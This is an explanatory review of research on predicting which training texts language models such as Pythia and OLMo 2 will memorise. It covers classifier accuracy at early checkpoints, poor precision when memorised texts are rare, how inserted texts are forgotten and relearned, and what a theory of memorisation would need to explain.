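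Eichin and colleagues also tested whether their decomposition identifies the right parameters. They ranked the model's internal parameters by how much each had contributed to learning the 64 memorised texts up to step 2,000, then set the top 0.02% to zero in the final model. The model could then reproduce almost none of the texts. When they ranked the parameters using contributions from more of the training run, zeroing 0.002% was enough, and the loss on the unmemorised texts rose only slightly. This is good evidence about where the model stores the memorised texts, but it does not test the explanation of forgetting.

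### Forecasting from one checkpoint

To predict memorisation from these measurements, Eichin and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate the memorised texts from the others. Each classifier used a single checkpoint. Its inputs were the loss on a text and five features from the decomposition: sensitivity, the size of the text's own update, and the text's alignment with itself, with other training data and with weight decay. They trained it on five sixths of the texts and tested it on the rest, rotating until every text had been tested.

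| Model and step | Loss alone | Five features alone | Loss and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, up to step 256 | 67–69% | 67–69% | 67–69% |
| Pythia-1B, step 10,000 | 84.4% | 75.0% | 90.6% |
| Pythia-1B, step 40,000 | | | 96.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 10,000 | 77.3% | | 88.3% |

Guessing would be right half the time. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Pythia was trained for 143,000 steps, so step 10,000 is about 7% of the way through training and step 40,000 is about 28%.

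At step 10,000, adding the features to loss raises the number of texts the classifier gets right, out of 128, from 108 to 116 for the small model and from 99 to 113 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The gain on the small model could be partly due to chance. The gain on the large model is more convincing, and loss alone did not catch up there until the last checkpoint. Eichin and colleagues explain that larger models also predict unmemorised texts well, so a low loss is a weaker sign of memorisation.

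Some of the early success must come from how easy the texts are to learn. By about step 1,000, the model's loss was already lower on recollected texts than on unmemorised ones. Pythia makes about one and a half passes through this version of its training data, so a text with five copies would have only about a one in 20 chance of appearing by then. The model was therefore better at predicting most of the recollected texts before it had trained on them. This early gap is still useful for forecasting, but it is weak evidence for Eichin and colleagues' view that much memorisation happens this early.

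Some of the classifier's accuracy may also come from detecting which texts the model had already trained on. The unmemorised texts come from the end of the training data, so the early checkpoints had seldom trained on them, while the memorised texts can come from anywhere in the data.

The memorisation labels are uncertain. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce the exact match for 10–20% of the texts that Biderman and colleagues had listed as memorised, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. Usually only a few tokens differed, but one wrong token is enough to fail the test.

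Calculating the features for a whole corpus would take too much compute, because the program calculates gradients for each text at 100 points along the update. Doing this for the first 64 tokens of every Pythia sequence, at just one checkpoint, would take about three times as much compute as training the model. Eichin and colleagues suggest looking for substitutes that need less compute, based on the gradients that training already produces. The amount of compute matters less to a developer with a short list of sensitive texts, the situation Biderman and colleagues had in mind.

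### When only one text in a hundred is memorised

Half of the 128 texts were memorised, but in a real corpus the share is far smaller. Suppose a model memorises 1,000 of 100,000 texts, and a classifier is 90.6% accurate on both the memorised and the unmemorised ones. It would flag 906 of the memorised texts and 9,306 of the other 99,000, so only about 9% of the flagged texts would be memorised.

The table compares this with the exact-match forecast from the first checkpoint of Pythia-12B, using its measured precision and recall.

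| Forecast | Memorised texts flagged | Other texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, step 10,000 (9.4% errors) | 906 | 9,306 | 9% |
| Classifier, step 40,000 (3.9% errors) | 961 | 3,861 | 20% |
| Exact match, first checkpoint | 500 | 45 | 92% |

This comparison is rough because the models and the selection of texts differ. Still, it shows that a classifier can be right about nine texts in ten and have far lower precision than a test that misses half of the memorised texts. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that unmemorised text is easier to predict than memorised text. This helps little, because there is so much unmemorised text that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

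The classifier could flag only the texts it is most confident about. To find 90% of the memorised texts and have half of its flags be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of the unmemorised ones. The experiment had only 64 unmemorised texts, so a single error would give an error rate of 1.6%. Testing whether the classifier can be that accurate would take thousands of ordinary texts.

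A precision of 9% might still be acceptable to a developer who can spare some data, because deleting the flagged tenth of a collection would remove about nine tenths of the texts the model would otherwise memorise. Biderman and colleagues would also accept low precision in exchange for high recall. But the remaining texts might then become easier to memorise, as happened with images after researchers removed the most exposed ones.

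### Texts that the model learns and then forgets

An early forecast can also fail because the model later forgets the text. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this by controlling when texts entered the training data. The researchers inserted book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts, randomly choosing how many copies of each to include, from none to 256. In six runs with one-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, they inserted all the copies during one half or one quarter of training.

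Wei and colleagues report that the final model had not memorised texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, although their tests can miss weaker memories. For passages with 256 copies, measured memorisation rose as the model saw the copies, peaked after the last one, and then declined. The model memorised more when all the copies came in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

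These runs do not isolate the effect of forgetting. Texts that appear late in training have less training after them, but the model may also learn from them at a different learning rate and when it is already better at modelling language. Even so, the decline after the last copy shows that the model was losing what it had learned.

In *Hubble*, memorisation of the inserted texts faded even though they had many copies, whereas most of the texts Pythia had memorised by its first checkpoint were still memorised at the end of training. This is probably because copies of Pythia's memorised texts kept appearing. An early checkpoint therefore predicts final memorisation well only for texts that will appear again, which the developer can identify by searching the rest of the training data.

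Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026) measured forgetting after a single exposure. They picked one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs by coin flip, then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training with the picked documents replacing some of the data. The control was the Allen Institute for AI's original model, whose training data was the same except for these replacements.

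By the end, one exposure had raised a new document's log-probability by an average of 0.022 per token, after subtracting the change in its untrained partner. This is close to an average memorisation score. The test identified individual trained documents poorly, finding only 3.8% of them at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the untrained ones.

The average does not show how much the model forgot. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates gained 0.084 per token at first and kept 21% of that. Those inserted after update 20,000 gained only 0.022 but kept 82%. Both groups therefore ended up with about 0.018, so the final model alone does not show the effect of timing. The learning rate fell steadily to zero, so the early documents had a larger initial effect, which then had more time to fade. The match depends on this learning-rate schedule, and a different one could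 favour early or late documents.

This may help explain why researchers disagreed about whether a text's position in the training data affects memorisation in Pythia. An early analysis found that it did not, and Biderman and colleagues relied on this when they suggested moving sensitive texts to the start. Later work found that position does matter. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), for example, found stronger signs of memorisation for sequences from the second pass through the data than from the first.

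Wei and colleagues also recommend putting sensitive texts early in training, but their reason is that the model then has more time to forget them. The two aims conflict to some extent, because moving a text to the start makes an early check possible but less representative of the final model. A model that fails to memorise the text at the start may still memorise a copy near the end, and if it does memorise the early text, that memory may fade. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, a check soon after exposure would have overstated the final effect of the earliest documents by a factor of nearly five.

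A model can also regain a text it has forgotten. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* tracked email addresses during training and found that a model often did not memorise an address when it first trained on it. Some addresses became extractable, stopped being so, and became extractable again after the model trained on other text that shared short sequences with them. A developer who deletes every later copy of an address could therefore still miss the text that makes it extractable again.

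### What a theory would need to explain

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat the forecasting problem as still open. They pose it as follows: given a dataset in a fixed order, predict which sequences a large model will memorise without training that model. They argue that repetition and recency are not enough to answer this, and that a theory would have to combine three factors:

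- how much capacity the model has left
- how well it already handles language, since a very early model may be unable to represent a long passage
- what other data is competing for the same capacity at that stage

Models seem to absorb new sequences most readily about 10–20% of the way through training. This peak would come at the very beginning if only spare capacity mattered, and at the end if only language skills did, so explaining it requires combining the two factors.

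Eichin and colleagues' results bear on two of the three factors. The alignment with other data that they computed directly measures competition, at least for one step. They also found that Pythia's performance on a grammar test levelled off around step 10,000, shortly before their forecasts became accurate, which fits the idea that a model needs some language skills first. They did not measure the third factor, remaining capacity. The learning rate probably belongs on the list too, since it largely determined how strongly OLMo 2 learned from a document at each stage.

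The position paper also describes the 2023 work as showing that intermediate checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models. The corrected figures do not support this for recall, the share of memorised texts correctly predicted, at equal compute. At 58% of the final run's compute, recall was 79.5% for the smaller model and 71.1% for the checkpoint, although the two figures come from different sets of sequences.

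Its authors want forecasts to lead to intervention during training, and eventually to training procedures that produce the intended result from the start. They add that a forecast can be accurate without explaining anything, for example if someone fits a curve to past training runs. By that standard, Eichin and colleagues' classifier is a modest step forward, because its features have a meaning that other experiments can test. Someone could insert two texts with equal loss but different alignment with the rest of the training data, and check whether the model forgets the one the decomposition predicts.

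Chance may limit how well even a good theory can predict memorisation. *Privacy Ripple Effects* suggests that which texts a model memorises depends more on the random sampling of training data than researchers had assumed. If a model memorises a text in half of the runs on the same data in different orders, no forecast made without knowing the order can do better than chance on that text. Prediction is easier when the order is fixed, as the position paper proposes, but a developer who changes the data in response to a forecast also changes the run it was predicting.
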